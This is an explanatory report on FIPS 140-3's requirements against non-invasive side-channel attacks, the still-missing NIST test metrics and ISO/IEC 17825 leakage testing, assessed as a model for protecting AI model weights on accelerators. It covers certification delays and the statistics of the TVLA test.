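# FIPS 140 non-invasive attack requirements as a model for protecting AI model weights on accelerators

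## Cryptographic modules, accelerators and side channels

FIPS 140-3 is the standard the US and Canadian governments use to evaluate cryptographic hardware and software. It took effect in 2019 and sets four security levels for products that protect secret keys. On paper, the upper two levels include tested protection against attackers who only measure a device's power use, electromagnetic emissions or running time, without opening it.

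AI developers also need to protect a secret inside hardware, the model weights, which are the learned numbers that define a trained neural network. Models run on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and TPUs (Google's tensor processing units) built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. These chips give off physical signals as they compute, just as the chip in a payment card does. Could a standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys also specify protection for chips that hold model weights?

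Protecting the weights matters because someone who steals them needs little else to run the model. According to RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, a thief would also need computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words or so, and the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights. A developer that offers a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. By RAND's count, a leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024.

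### What a cryptographic module is

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptography inside a defined boundary, and that a laboratory tests as one unit. One example is the hardware security module, a locked-down computer that a bank might keep in its data center. It creates and stores keys, uses them to sign or decrypt data that other computers send it, and returns the results without releasing the keys. Other examples include smart cards and secure elements, the small chips that guard keys in devices such as phones (ISO/IEC, 2024).

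Cryptographic modules take many forms. NIST's *IUT List*, a register of modules that laboratories had under test on November 28, 2026, includes AMD's Versal, a programmable chip, and a module for a cockpit voice and flight data recorder. Some modules are pure software. Certificate 5581 from NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) covers a library for programs written in Go.

US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive but unclassified information with cryptography. This also applies to modules that contractors operate for them. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* overview, the government treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext. The standard is voluntary for private companies, including AI developers protecting their own weights.

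Certificates come from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A vendor takes its module to an independent, accredited laboratory, which tests it and sends the results to the CMVP. The CMVP reviews the results, settles any questions with the laboratory and issues the certificate, normally for five years. Over 1,000 modules hold active certificates. The process is slow. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that authorizes cloud services, counted 285 modules in review and another 234 in laboratory testing in July 2026, which it called a big backlog.

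### Levels, areas and editions

The levels exist because modules protect different kinds of data in different settings. A working group from government and industry developed the first edition, FIPS 140-1, which came out in 1994. According to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the group considered data ranging from low-value administrative records to million-dollar funds transfers and data that protects lives, and settings ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. Level 1 is the lowest and Level 4 the highest, and each adds security to the one below. An agency picks the level that suits its data and premises, so it need not pay for a module built for an unprotected location if the module will stay in a guarded facility. The levels are qualitative, so a Level 3 certificate does not specify how many hours or dollars an attacker would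 have to spend.

Requirements fall into eleven areas:

- specification of the module, including its boundary
- interfaces
- roles, services and authentication
- software and firmware security
- operating environment
- physical security
- non-invasive security
- management of sensitive security parameters, such as keys
- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance, which covers matters such as design and maintenance
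- mitigation of other attacks

A certificate gives an overall level and lists exceptions by area. The Go library, for example, has Level 1 overall, with "N/A" for both physical and non-invasive security. A buyer therefore can't infer anything about side channels from the label "FIPS 140-3 validated" without reading the certificate.

FIPS 140-2 replaced the first edition in 2001, after changes in technology and comments from vendors, laboratories and users. NIST reviewed the standard five years later but found no consensus on how to proceed until ISO and IEC published the 2012 revision of their own standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which was based on the earlier FIPS editions. FIPS 140-3 followed in March 2019. It is short because it refers to ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and to a companion standard for the tests, as NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page explains. NIST described the major changes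 as "limited to the introduction of non-invasive physical requirements". These requirements are the newest part of the scheme and the most directly relevant to leakage from accelerators. FIPS 140-2 modules, however, remained acceptable for new federal systems until September 21, 2026.

Two of NIST's assumptions seem to fit model weights poorly. NIST named hackers, political activists and economic competitors as example adversaries, whereas RAND thinks developers of the most capable models must also plan for high-priority operations by nation-states. NIST also said the primary goal of a security system is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two 2023 models. If those figures are even a rough guide to what a thief would gain, the payoff is far larger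 than the million-dollar transfers of 1994. Neither point rules the scheme out. NIST cautions that conformance is not enough to make a module secure, and it leaves the operator to judge whether the protection suits the information.

### What an accelerator does with weights

Engineers call the running of a trained model inference. A neural network consists of layers, and in each layer the accelerator computes a large number of sums of the form

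y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the layer's inputs, the w's are weights, and b is a learned constant that RAND counts among the weights. The function f is simple and fixed, and one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero. The results become the next layer's inputs, and so on until the model produces its answer.

A large model has far too many weights to fit on the accelerator chip. RAND estimated in 2024 that a leading model needs terabytes of storage. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of hardware attacks on accelerators and defenses against them, describes the usual design, in which the weights are stored in memory chips beside the accelerator, sometimes inside the same package. The accelerator fetches them over a bus into small on-chip buffers as needed, and an array of arithmetic units multiplies many weights by many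 inputs at the same time.

Careful owners encrypt model weights on disk and on the network, but ordinary arithmetic units can only multiply the actual numbers, so the weights are normally unencrypted when they reach those units. Similarly, a hardware security module has to use the actual key to decrypt anything. During inference, the weights also stay fixed across requests while the inputs change, much as a smart card applies the same key to many messages.

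### Why computation leaks

A chip is made of transistors, which act as switches. When a transistor switches, electric charge moves, which draws power and produces electromagnetic radiation. Which transistors switch depends on the data, so the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data. Timing can also carry information if a circuit or program takes longer on some values than on others. A side channel is any physical by-product of computation, such as power use, electromagnetic emission or timing, that carries information about the data processed.

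Governments took the problem seriously early on, and the United States spent heavily on TEMPEST, a classified program to stop equipment from leaking information through its electromagnetic emissions. The turning point for commercial products came in June 1998, when the cryptographer Kocher (1998) announced in *Differential Power Analysis* that Cryptography Research had tried power measurements on a large number of smart cards and found every one vulnerable. Kocher did not believe that any card on the market was immune. In a fuller 1999 paper, also titled *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun reported that they had extracted keys from almost 50 products in a variety of physical forms, and that digital sampling equipment for such work sold for under $400.

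Some devices revealed their keys in a single power recording, because they ran different instructions for different key bits and those instructions drew different amounts of power. Differential power analysis is statistical and much more powerful. In one of the paper's measurements, a single bit's effect on the current was several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that instant, too small to detect in one recording but clear across 10,000. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so averaging 10,000 of them reduces it a hundredfold, while the bit's effect stays the same size. A weaker signal or added noise therefore only raises the number of measurements an attacker needs.

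Smart cards are unusually exposed because the person holding the card may be the attacker. Kocher noted in 1998 that well-filtered power supplies and shielding can make the attacks infeasible in physically large systems, but advised against relying on these measures alone where an attacker might gain possession of the device. An accelerator in a guarded data center is closer to the large system, while one in a camera or a car is closer to the smart card.

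Accelerators use the same kind of transistors as cryptographic modules and leak for the same reasons, but what an observer can learn from the leakage may differ. Lee and colleagues point out that a measurement picks up many arithmetic units at once, each processing a different weight-input pair, and that most published attacks have targeted a model's structure rather than its individual weights.

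### Non-invasive attacks and their neighbors

A non-invasive attack reads side channels without physical contact with components inside the module's boundary. ISO/IEC (2020) describes the analysis as passive because the attacker only collects what the device gives off. This makes the attack hard to detect, since the device keeps working normally and shows no damage afterwards. Most of these attacks still require physical access to the equipment, although Lee and colleagues cite demonstrations of remote attacks, for example through a software interface meant for power monitoring.

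Invasive attacks involve opening the package. An attacker may place fine probes on the chip's wiring to read values directly, or strip and photograph the chip layer by layer to reconstruct its design. FIPS 140-3 covers such tampering under physical security. The distinction between invasive and non-invasive attacks depends on where the module's boundary lies. For example, probing the bus between an accelerator and its memory involves contact with an internal component only if the memory is inside the boundary.

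In a fault attack, the attacker actively disturbs the chip, for example with a glitch in its power supply or a laser pulse, so that it makes mistakes. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, treats these "perturbation attacks" separately from non-invasive side-channel attacks. Faults in a neural network mainly threaten the correctness of its answers, but researchers have shown that they can also expose its weights.

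A customer with ordinary access can also approximate a model without touching or measuring any hardware, by sending it a large number of questions and training a second model to imitate the answers. RAND counts such mimicry as a risk alongside theft, although it does not yield the weights themselves. Shielding the chip would not prevent it, because the copyist uses only the answers that the developer chooses to provide.

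Protection against side channels does not help if an intruder can read the file containing the weights. An accelerator takes its work from a host computer, and Lee and colleagues warn that someone with full administrative control of that host might be able to read data coming from the host without a sophisticated attack on the accelerator.

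## What the standard requires at each level and how far it is enforced

FIPS 140-3 has a separate area for non-invasive security, but NIST has not yet approved the test metrics that laboratories would need to check it. Those metrics belong in a different document, which NIST has left unfinished since 2020. A vendor can therefore earn a Level 3 or Level 4 certificate without any laboratory measuring how much its module leaks.

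### How a requirement becomes a test

ISO/IEC 24759, the companion standard to ISO/IEC 19790, restates each requirement as an "assertion", a statement that must be true of the module. For each assertion, it lists the evidence that the vendor must supply and the checks that the laboratory must perform. NIST may add, change or delete evidence and checks for the CMVP, and it does so in the SP 800-140 series of publications.

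*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) contains NIST's changes for most areas. A laboratory has to describe its method for a check and summarize what it found, not just answer yes or no. For some checks on how a module handles keys, the vendor has the burden of proof, and the tester must ask for more information if anything in the vendor's reasoning is uncertain.

Key erasure is one requirement that laboratories do test. Every module must offer a way to erase the keys it stores unprotected. The tester gives the erase command and then tries to perform cryptographic operations with each key that should be gone. Laboratories also test the hard casing or coating that protects some modules at Levels 3 and 4. The tester checks its hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures that the vendor intends the module to withstand.

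In both examples, the laboratory tests the product itself rather than relying on the vendor's description. Testing for non-invasive security should work the same way at the upper two levels. Schaffer enters "No change" for this area, so the CMVP uses the assertions and checks of ISO/IEC 24759 unchanged, but these checks depend on pass marks set elsewhere.

### The clause level by level

The non-invasive requirements are in clause 7.8 of ISO/IEC 19790. They protect critical security parameters, which are secret data, such as keys and passwords, whose disclosure would compromise the module. The cryptography is the same at all four levels, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). A Level 4 module is supposed to guard its keys better than a Level 1 module, but its encryption is no stronger.

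At Levels 1 and 2, the clause only requires documentation. The vendor must describe any techniques it has built into the module to mitigate non-invasive attacks, according to *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020), a guide by atsec, a company that tests cryptographic modules. A vendor that has built in none has nothing to describe. The laboratory reads the description but does not measure leakage. Even if the clause were fully enforced, a Level 1 or Level 2 certificate would therefore be weak evidence that a module resists side-channel attacks.

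At Levels 3 and 4, the laboratory must also test the mitigation techniques against approved metrics, which set out what to measure and what counts as a pass. Without these metrics, two laboratories could measure the same module under different conditions and reach different verdicts.

Levels 3 and 4 require the same type of work but use different metrics. For the non-invasive area, atsec counts six assertions, four items of vendor evidence and four laboratory checks at each of these levels, compared with five, three and three at Levels 1 and 2. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17825, sets the metrics for both levels and limits how much measuring the laboratory does. If those limits are the main difference between the levels, a Level 4 module has to withstand a more persistent attacker, but not necessarily a different type of attack.

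Four checks is a small share of the 480 that atsec counts for a Level 3 module, 68 of which concern physical security. But the number of checks is a poor measure of effort, because checking a document might take minutes, while a leakage test requires measuring equipment, a working module and many recordings for each cryptographic function.

### From the 2007 draft to the 2025 edition

FIPS 140-2, the 2001 standard, listed power analysis and timing analysis among the "other attacks" that a vendor might choose to mitigate, and had no separate area for leakage. By atsec's count, the "other attacks" area had one assertion at every level, with two items of vendor evidence and two laboratory checks.

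NIST's first draft of FIPS 140-3, published in 2007, made non-invasive attacks a separate area of requirements and proposed five security levels instead of four. A revised draft in 2009 went back to four levels but kept the requirements on non-invasive attacks. Neither draft became a standard, and the requirements reached the final FIPS 140-3, published in 2019, through the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790.

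atsec's summary lists many changes besides the non-invasive requirements, which NIST presented as the main novelty. For example, Level 4 modules must now use multi-factor authentication, and modules at Levels 3 and 4 must run periodic self-tests automatically. The number of laboratory checks at Level 3 rose from 367 to 480. Laboratories can apply most of these additions today, but they still can't apply the leakage tests for non-invasive attacks.

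The text of the clause appears to have changed little. In the 2012 edition it is undivided and about a page long, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2012) records that a 2015 correction altered its requirement 08.04. The 2025 edition divides the clause into general requirements, Levels 1 and 2, Level 3, and Level 4. The new test standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), which has the same main title as the 2025 requirements, divides its checks in the same way. ISO/IEC says that the requirements as a whole were reworded and rearranged for clarity, with some additions and deletions.

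The more important change for leakage is that the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 adds ISO/IEC 17825 to Annex F, which lists approved test metrics. An evaluator who follows that edition therefore has a requirement, two levels of testing and a published test method.

This doesn't help a module in the CMVP, which still uses the 2012 and 2017 editions of the ISO/IEC standards. The FIPS 140-3 text provides for the latest editions to apply, but Schaffer's test requirements specify the older ones, and NIST still listed those in January 2026. Adopting the 2025 edition would not be enough, because NIST replaces Annex F with its own publication.

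The enforcement gap therefore comes from the US and Canadian program, not the international standard. A company buying accelerators could require the standard's 2025 edition in a contract, with Annex F unchanged, and hire a laboratory to test against it. The company would still have to decide how rules written for cryptographic keys should apply to model weights.

### The missing test metrics

NIST replaced the international Annex F with SP 800-140F, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020). NIST published a draft in October 2019 and the final version in March 2020, six months before the CMVP began to accept modules under FIPS 140-3. Despite its title, the document left the metrics undefined, and laboratories couldn't fall back on Annex F because SP 800-140F had replaced it.

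CMVP guidance 12.A, issued in May 2021, places protections against non-invasive attacks under a different area, "mitigation of other attacks", until NIST defines the metrics in SP 800-140F. This catch-all area covered leakage under FIPS 140-2.

The requirements there are much lighter. Through Level 3, the vendor documents the attacks it claims to mitigate, and the laboratory checks this documentation. At Level 4, the vendor must also document how it tested whether its protections work. That requirement is new in FIPS 140-3 and is useful because it at least makes the vendor run and describe some kind of test. But the vendor chooses the test, and the laboratory isn't required to repeat it.

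| Level | What clause 7.8 requires | What the CMVP requires until NIST defines the metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The vendor documents any protections against non-invasive attacks | The vendor documents the attacks it claims to mitigate |
| 3 | The laboratory also tests the protections against Level 3 metrics | The same as at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The laboratory also tests the protections against Level 4 metrics | The vendor also documents how it tested its protections |

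In practice, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 currently adds no requirements to protect against an attacker who only measures a module's leakage. Level 3 is stricter in other areas. For example, its physical security rules require the vendor either to build in a response to abnormal temperature and voltage or to have the laboratory test how the module behaves under those conditions. This is relevant to some of the fault attacks described earlier, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply.

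In August 2021, NIST released a draft revision of SP 800-140F, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021), and gave the public a month to comment. It released draft revisions of two related publications at the same time, one on approved cryptographic functions and one on methods for generating and establishing keys. By January 2026 both of those had reached a second revision, while the first revision of SP 800-140F was still a draft. In a planning note dated January 21, 2025, NIST said it "continues to develop this publication" but gave no date for finishing it.

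The guidance of November 20, 2026 leaves 12.A unchanged. It adds two entries on random number generation and one on environmental testing, and updates several on algorithms and self-tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026), a log of every change to the guidance, records more than 20 updates since May 2021, none of which lists a revision of 12.A.

The interim arrangement has lasted more than five years, which is longer than a certificate is normally valid. A certificate issued under guidance 12.A could therefore have expired without NIST ever defining the metrics. FIPS 140-3 requires a review at least every five years, a period that ended in March 2024.

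There is a reasonable case for waiting to approve a test. A poor test could be worse than none, because buyers would trust modules that passed but might still leak. The present arrangement at least doesn't certify leakage resistance that nobody has measured. Vendors would also have to redesign products to meet whatever NIST approved, so a mistake would be expensive to undo.

But waiting also has a drawback, because vendors have little reason to pay for protections that earn no credit. NIST could introduce leakage testing before the test is perfect, starting with a period in which laboratories report results that don't yet affect the certificate. The CMVP took a similar approach in April 2026, when it strongly recommended that vendors evaluate the physical noise sources in their random number generators under several operating conditions and said that this would become mandatory after December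 31, 2026.

A scheme for protecting model weights on accelerators could borrow the structure of clause 7.8, with documentation at the lower levels and measurement at the upper ones. But if the levels are published before the metrics, the scheme may end up where NIST is now. Accelerator vendors would be able to advertise a high level well before anyone could test the leakage part of it.

### What a certificate reveals

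The "N/A" the Go library has for non-invasive security can also appear on a certificate with an overall rating of Level 3 or 4, because the clause has no metrics to apply at those levels. The entry means the CMVP did not assess the area, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the module leaks badly or resists every known attack.

The security policy, a public document that accompanies each certificate, is more useful. It describes the module and the rules for operating it. ISO/IEC 19790 prescribes its contents and their order, with separate headings for non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks. Under the current guidance, a vendor that has protected its module against power analysis should describe the protection under mitigation of other attacks.

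Two hardware security modules could therefore have the same Level 3 entries on their certificates even if one has extensive side-channel protection and the other has none. The difference would appear only in their security policies, where the buyer would be relying on the vendor's claims. A buyer who wants measured evidence has to use another scheme, such as the European smart card evaluations for which ENISA publishes guidance, or commission private tests.

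A leakage problem can affect a validation in one indirect way. Vendors must list any entries that the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog contains for their module. For each one, they must show that it isn't relevant to security or explain how they have dealt with it, and the laboratory checks the answer. If researchers found that a module leaked its keys and the flaw received a CVE entry, the vendor would have to respond to it. This depends on somebody outside the program having studied that module and published the result. Specialized hardware that few researchers can obtain might go unexamined for years.

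### How a module gets its certificate

The vendor first decides what belongs to the module and which level to aim for. It prepares the documentation, including a hardware block diagram that labels every connection with the type of information it carries. It also has to identify the software each processor in the module runs, the memory that holds the code and data, and the other hardware the processor communicates with. This is manageable for a smart card but would be a much larger job for an accelerator, unless the vendor sought validation only for a small security block inside the chip.

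The vendor then hires an accredited laboratory, which must meet requirements for its staff, equipment, methods and reporting. The laboratory compares the documentation with the product, runs the operational tests and reports the result of each check. The cryptographic algorithms go through a separate testing program, and the module's report cites the resulting certificates.

The module then waits for a CMVP reviewer. During the coordination stage, the laboratory may have to go back to the vendor for answers or changes in response to the reviewer's comments. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) also provides for cost-recovery fees and for modules to go on hold during the process.

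The certificate applies to particular versions of the module. Every module must be able to report its name and version in a form that matches the validation records, and the version must change when an operator loads new software or firmware. The new version differs from the one the laboratory tested, so the vendor must submit the change. The amount of new testing and review depends on what changed.

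When a vendor fixes a security flaw, operators must either install the fix and run a version that has no certificate yet, or keep the certified version with the flaw. This problem would be more frequent for accelerators, whose vendors regularly update firmware and drivers to improve performance and support new models.

Leakage testing would make revalidation harder still. A functional test can establish that new firmware produces the same outputs as the old version. But two programs with identical outputs can use different instructions or process data in a different order, which may change their power use. An update that leaves outputs unchanged could therefore undo a protection against side channels. A scheme for accelerators would need a rule for which updates require new measurements.

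### The wait and the pace of new accelerators

By a rough estimate, the 285 modules that FedRAMP counted in review in July 2026 are well over a year's work for the CMVP. More than 1,000 certificates are active and each lasts five years, so the program would have to issue a little over 200 a year to keep that number steady. The wait for a particular module could be quite different, because minor updates need less review than new products and the program doesn't issue certificates at a constant rate.

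Laboratory testing comes before this wait. For a new and complicated product, the whole process will probably take more than a year, even if the laboratory finds no serious problems.

Accelerator vendors release products on a faster schedule. Nvidia, the leading supplier of data center accelerators, announced in 2024 that it would start releasing new products every year. Google announced new generations of its TPU in May 2024 and April 2025. If a vendor sent each new accelerator to a laboratory on the day it went on sale, the next one would often be on sale before the certificate arrived.

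Validation is voluntary for AI developers, and they are unlikely to wait for new chips to be certified. A new generation of chips can offer far more computing power for the same money and electricity, and a developer that used only certified hardware would train and run its models on older chips than its competitors.

The mismatch matters less for hardware that stays in use for a long time. Data centers often keep accelerators running for several years, and older ones may move from training to inference, where they still hold valuable weights. A certificate issued 18 months after a chip's release could cover most of its working life. But the newest models, whose weights a thief would most want, tend to run on the newest accelerators, which are the least likely to be certified yet.

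Official lists can be slow to include new hardware. Many processors have built-in instructions that speed up encryption, and the CMVP keeps a list of the ones it recognizes. According to the guidance log, it added Amazon's Graviton4 processor in August 2026, although Amazon had announced the chip in November 2023. The CMVP may not have spent all that time on the request, since it adds entries only when somebody asks for them. Vendors of new products must use processor features from the list, so they also have to allow time for listing.

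### Ways to shorten the wait

The CMVP has tried several ways to speed up validation, including an interim validation with a lighter review and a certificate that lasts two years instead of five. The shorter term would suit an accelerator better than a bank's hardware security module, because accelerators have a shorter commercial life. A lighter review also makes the CMVP rely more heavily on the laboratory. That may be acceptable for routine documentation, but a leakage test involves many decisions about equipment and measurement, and an experienced reviewer might catch mistakes in them.

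Vendors can also spread the cost of validation across a product family. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*, one certificate can cover several hardware modules if the differences between them fall into approved categories. A similar rule might help a company that sells the same accelerator on different circuit boards, but for leakage it would have to account for the boards, because the power supply and layout around a chip affect what an attacker can measure.

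NIST also runs the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Project, which works with vendors and laboratories to replace long written reports with structured evidence that software can check. Much of the current delay comes from people reading and discussing documents, so the project could shorten the queue considerably if it succeeds. It would save less time on laboratory testing, because someone would still have to connect the equipment, operate the module and collect the recordings, although software could process the recordings and apply the pass threshold.

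Reusing test evidence perhaps has the most potential for hardware that changes every year. In September 2025 the CMVP added guidance on reusing evidence from physical security tests, and in April 2026 it did the same for evidence about memory that can't be reprogrammed. If a vendor puts a new circuit in a casing that a laboratory has already tested, there may be little point in testing the casing again. Leakage evidence is harder to reuse because it depends on the circuit itself, and a new accelerator generation usually changes the arithmetic units, the memory and the manufacturing process together. A vendor that wanted to reuse it would have to keep the protected part of the chip the same between generations.

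## How resistance to non-invasive attacks is tested

ISO/IEC 17825 specifies how a laboratory should measure a module's leakage at Levels 3 and 4 and what counts as a pass. The CMVP doesn't apply the standard while NIST's metrics are unfinished, but it is the closest thing to a ready-made leakage test for accelerators. The first edition is *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (ISO, 2016). A second edition with the same title (ISO, 2024) replaced it in January 2024.

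Both editions describe a "push-button" approach, with tests that are technically sound, repeatable and moderate in cost. The tester follows a fixed procedure instead of inventing attacks, so two laboratories testing the same module should get similar results. The tester also treats the module as a closed box, sending it inputs and measuring it from outside its boundary.

### What the laboratory checks

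The laboratory tests timing first. It measures how long an operation takes with several keys and the same input, then with the same key and several inputs. The module fails if the time depends on the key or the input.

A module that passes goes on to simple power analysis, in which the laboratory looks for a recognizable sequence of operations in the recordings. RSA, for example, consists of squarings and multiplications, and their order can reveal the key. The last and most demanding stage is differential power analysis, the statistical method that Kocher and colleagues introduced. The laboratory can also apply both analyses to electromagnetic recordings.

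Before testing, the vendor has to describe the module's algorithms, its design and the conditions under which it is susceptible to side-channel analysis. The laboratory must be able to change the keys. The vendor should provide a signal that marks the start of each operation so the tester can line up the recordings.

A module can pass without a full measurement. It passes if the laboratory finds it can't measure a side channel, although the 2024 edition requires the laboratory to give a reason. It also passes if the test can't continue because the module limits how often it will repeat an operation. Accepting such a limit makes sense for a payment card that locks itself, because a thief would face the same limit. It would be a poor rule for an accelerator if the limit were in software that an attacker who controls the host computer could change.

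### How Levels 3 and 4 differ

Whitnall and Oswald (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, list the limits that the 2016 edition placed on the laboratory:

| Limit in the 2016 edition | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring time for one test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Measuring time for all tests | 72 hours | 288 hours |
| Number of recordings | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Noise reduction | Averaging over 10 | Spectrum analysis |
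| Shifting recordings to line them up | No | Yes |

The tenfold larger sample at Level 4 lets the laboratory detect a signal about a third as strong, because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the sample size. The laboratory can also use somewhat better signal processing.

The 2024 edition replaces the fixed number of recordings for differential analysis with a method for calculating how many the laboratory needs. It still limits the measuring time and sets separate values for the two levels. It also moves some specialized attacks on public-key cryptography out of the main text. ISO's final draft of this second edition (2023) puts them in an annex on emerging attacks, which laboratories don't have to test for.

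### The leakage test step by step

For ciphers such as AES, the differential stage doesn't require the laboratory to recover a key. It uses a leakage test, which only looks for evidence that the measurements depend on the data. Cryptography Research, the company behind the 1998 smart card results, proposed the test at a NIST workshop in 2011 under the name Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). Its main version works as follows:

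1. The laboratory loads a key and keeps it the same throughout.
2. It records the module's power use many times while the module encrypts one fixed input, and many times while it encrypts random inputs.
3. Each recording is a long series of readings, or sample points. At each point, the laboratory calculates the average reading for the fixed inputs and the average for the random inputs.
4. It calculates Welch's t statistic, which compares the difference between the two averages with the difference that chance alone would tend to produce.
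5. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any point, the laboratory repeats the test with new recordings. The module fails if the same point exceeds the threshold again in the same direction.

The formula for Welch's t is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average readings in the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations (how much individual readings vary), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recordings.

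The test works because a fixed input produces the same intermediate values inside the cipher every time, while random inputs produce many different ones. If power use depends on those values, its average will usually differ between the two sets. Masking is meant to prevent this by splitting each value into random shares, so that the averages are the same.

A difference doesn't always mean that the module is leaking its key. For example, when the chip reads its input, a fixed input will look different from random ones. When a result is in doubt, the tester can use the design documents to decide whether the flagged point depends on the key.

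### A worked example

Suppose that at one sample point the average reading is 10.02 units for the fixed input and 10.00 for random inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets. With 5,000 recordings in each set, or 10,000 in total, the denominator of the formula is √(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/5,000) = 0.01. The value of t is 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the module passes at this sample point.

With 50,000 recordings in each set, the formula's denominator falls to about 0.0032 and t rises to about 6.3. The module now fails, even though its leakage hasn't changed. A pass is therefore meaningful only for a given number of recordings. The result also depends on the inputs. *Rosita++* (2021), which describes a tool for removing leakage from cryptographic code, points out that other fixed inputs might reveal leakage that the chosen ones did not.

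The test can also indicate leakage in a module that has none, because t varies randomly around zero even without leakage. The chance that t falls above 4.5 or below −4.5 is about 6.8 in a million. That is negligible for one point, but the laboratory tests every point in a recording, and a recording can contain a great many, which makes a false positive more likely.

With a million independent points, the expected number of false alarms is 1,000,000 × 0.0000068 = 6.8. The chance of no false alarms is about e^−6.8, or 0.1%, so if a single alarm meant failure, a perfectly secure module would fail 99.9% of the time. With 100,000 points it would fail about half the time, and with 1,000 points less than 1% of the time.

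One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of points. To keep the overall rate at 5% with a million points, the laboratory would have to raise the threshold from 4.5 to about 5.45. Repeating the test, as TVLA requires, is even more effective against false alarms. With a million independent points, the chance that two separate runs both exceed 4.5 at the same point and in the same direction is about 1 in 43,000. Both remedies make weak leakage harder to detect.

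Real recordings give fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests, because neighboring points tend to vary together. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured this effect in electromagnetic recordings of a microcontroller running ML-KEM, a recent encryption standard. They sorted the recordings into two sets at random, so any alarm had to be false. A single test at the end, using the 4.5 threshold, gave a false alarm in 0 to 4.7% of trials. If the 13,000 to 20,000 points in each recording had been independent, the rate would have been roughly 8 to 13%.

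The rate rose to between 2.7 and 12.9% when they checked the results repeatedly as the recordings came in. Laboratories have an incentive to check repeatedly, since they can save time by stopping as soon as the result looks clear. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tried a test that allows for repeated checks, which needed about 1.7 to 2.4 times as many recordings as a test with a fixed end point to detect weak leakage with the same reliability. Their data came from one device, so the exact figures may not apply to other devices, but a standard for accelerators should at least specify when testers may check the results.

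### Whitnall and Oswald's criticism

Whitnall and Oswald found that the 2016 edition was much more prone to false alarms than the original TVLA. By their reading, it accepted a 5% false alarm rate at each point, whereas the 4.5 threshold implies about 0.001%. Although the standard kept the requirement to repeat the test, a module that leaked nothing would still be more likely than not to fail once the recordings reached 600 points. They concluded that a laboratory following the standard exactly would fail practically every device.

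In practice, evaluators commonly use the 4.5 threshold, which avoids most of these false alarms but makes the test less sensitive. The lower sensitivity matters because Whitnall and Oswald thought there were already too few recordings.

They expressed the strength of a leak as the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 in the worked example. They also chose 0.04 as a benchmark after attacking AES on an ARM processor, an older microcontroller and a radio-frequency identification chip. The weakest leaks that still let them recover part of the key had strengths between about 0.04 and 0.06.

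A laboratory would need 32,487 recordings to detect a leak of 0.04 at a single point 95% of the time, even with a lenient 5% false alarm rate. With the 10,000 recordings used at Level 3, it would detect the leak only about half the time. The 100,000 used at Level 4 would be more than enough.

A module usually leaks at more than one point, and the laboratory only has to find one of them. Whitnall and Oswald calculated that the Level 3 test would find at least one leaky point 93% of the time in one scenario based on the ARM recordings, where 30 of 1,400 points leaked. This again assumes the 5% rate, and with TVLA's stricter threshold they judged the Level 3 sample completely inadequate for leaks of this size.

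Neither level could reliably detect much weaker leaks. Reliably detecting a leak of strength 0.001 would require nearly 52 million recordings, and even the Level 4 test would find such a leak at a given point less than 4% of the time. Leaks this weak may still matter, because researchers have successfully attacked masked hardware using up to 500 million recordings.

The last criticism is that the test's coverage is limited. It compares only averages, one sample point at a time, so it can miss leakage that changes the spread of the readings or appears only when an attacker combines several points. It also uses a single key and a few inputs to represent all the others. Whitnall and Oswald recommended using larger samples, correcting properly for the number of points, and reporting the error rates and the weakest leak the test could detect.

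### How far the 2024 edition answers the criticism

The second edition's biggest improvement is in how sample size is chosen. A laboratory that calculates how many recordings it needs can, in principle, take enough to find a leak of a given strength. This is better than using the same number for every module, though the time limits still cap the total.

ISO says the test method in its standard gives "low to medium" assurance and that a closed-box test can't give high assurance. It warns that attackers with more resources or more sophisticated methods may succeed against a module that has passed. A certificate based on this standard should therefore be treated as weak evidence that a module would resist the nation-states that RAND expects to target the most capable models.

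The standard still concentrates on first-order attacks, the simplest kind, and doesn't require laboratories to try attacks that combine several measurement points to defeat masking.

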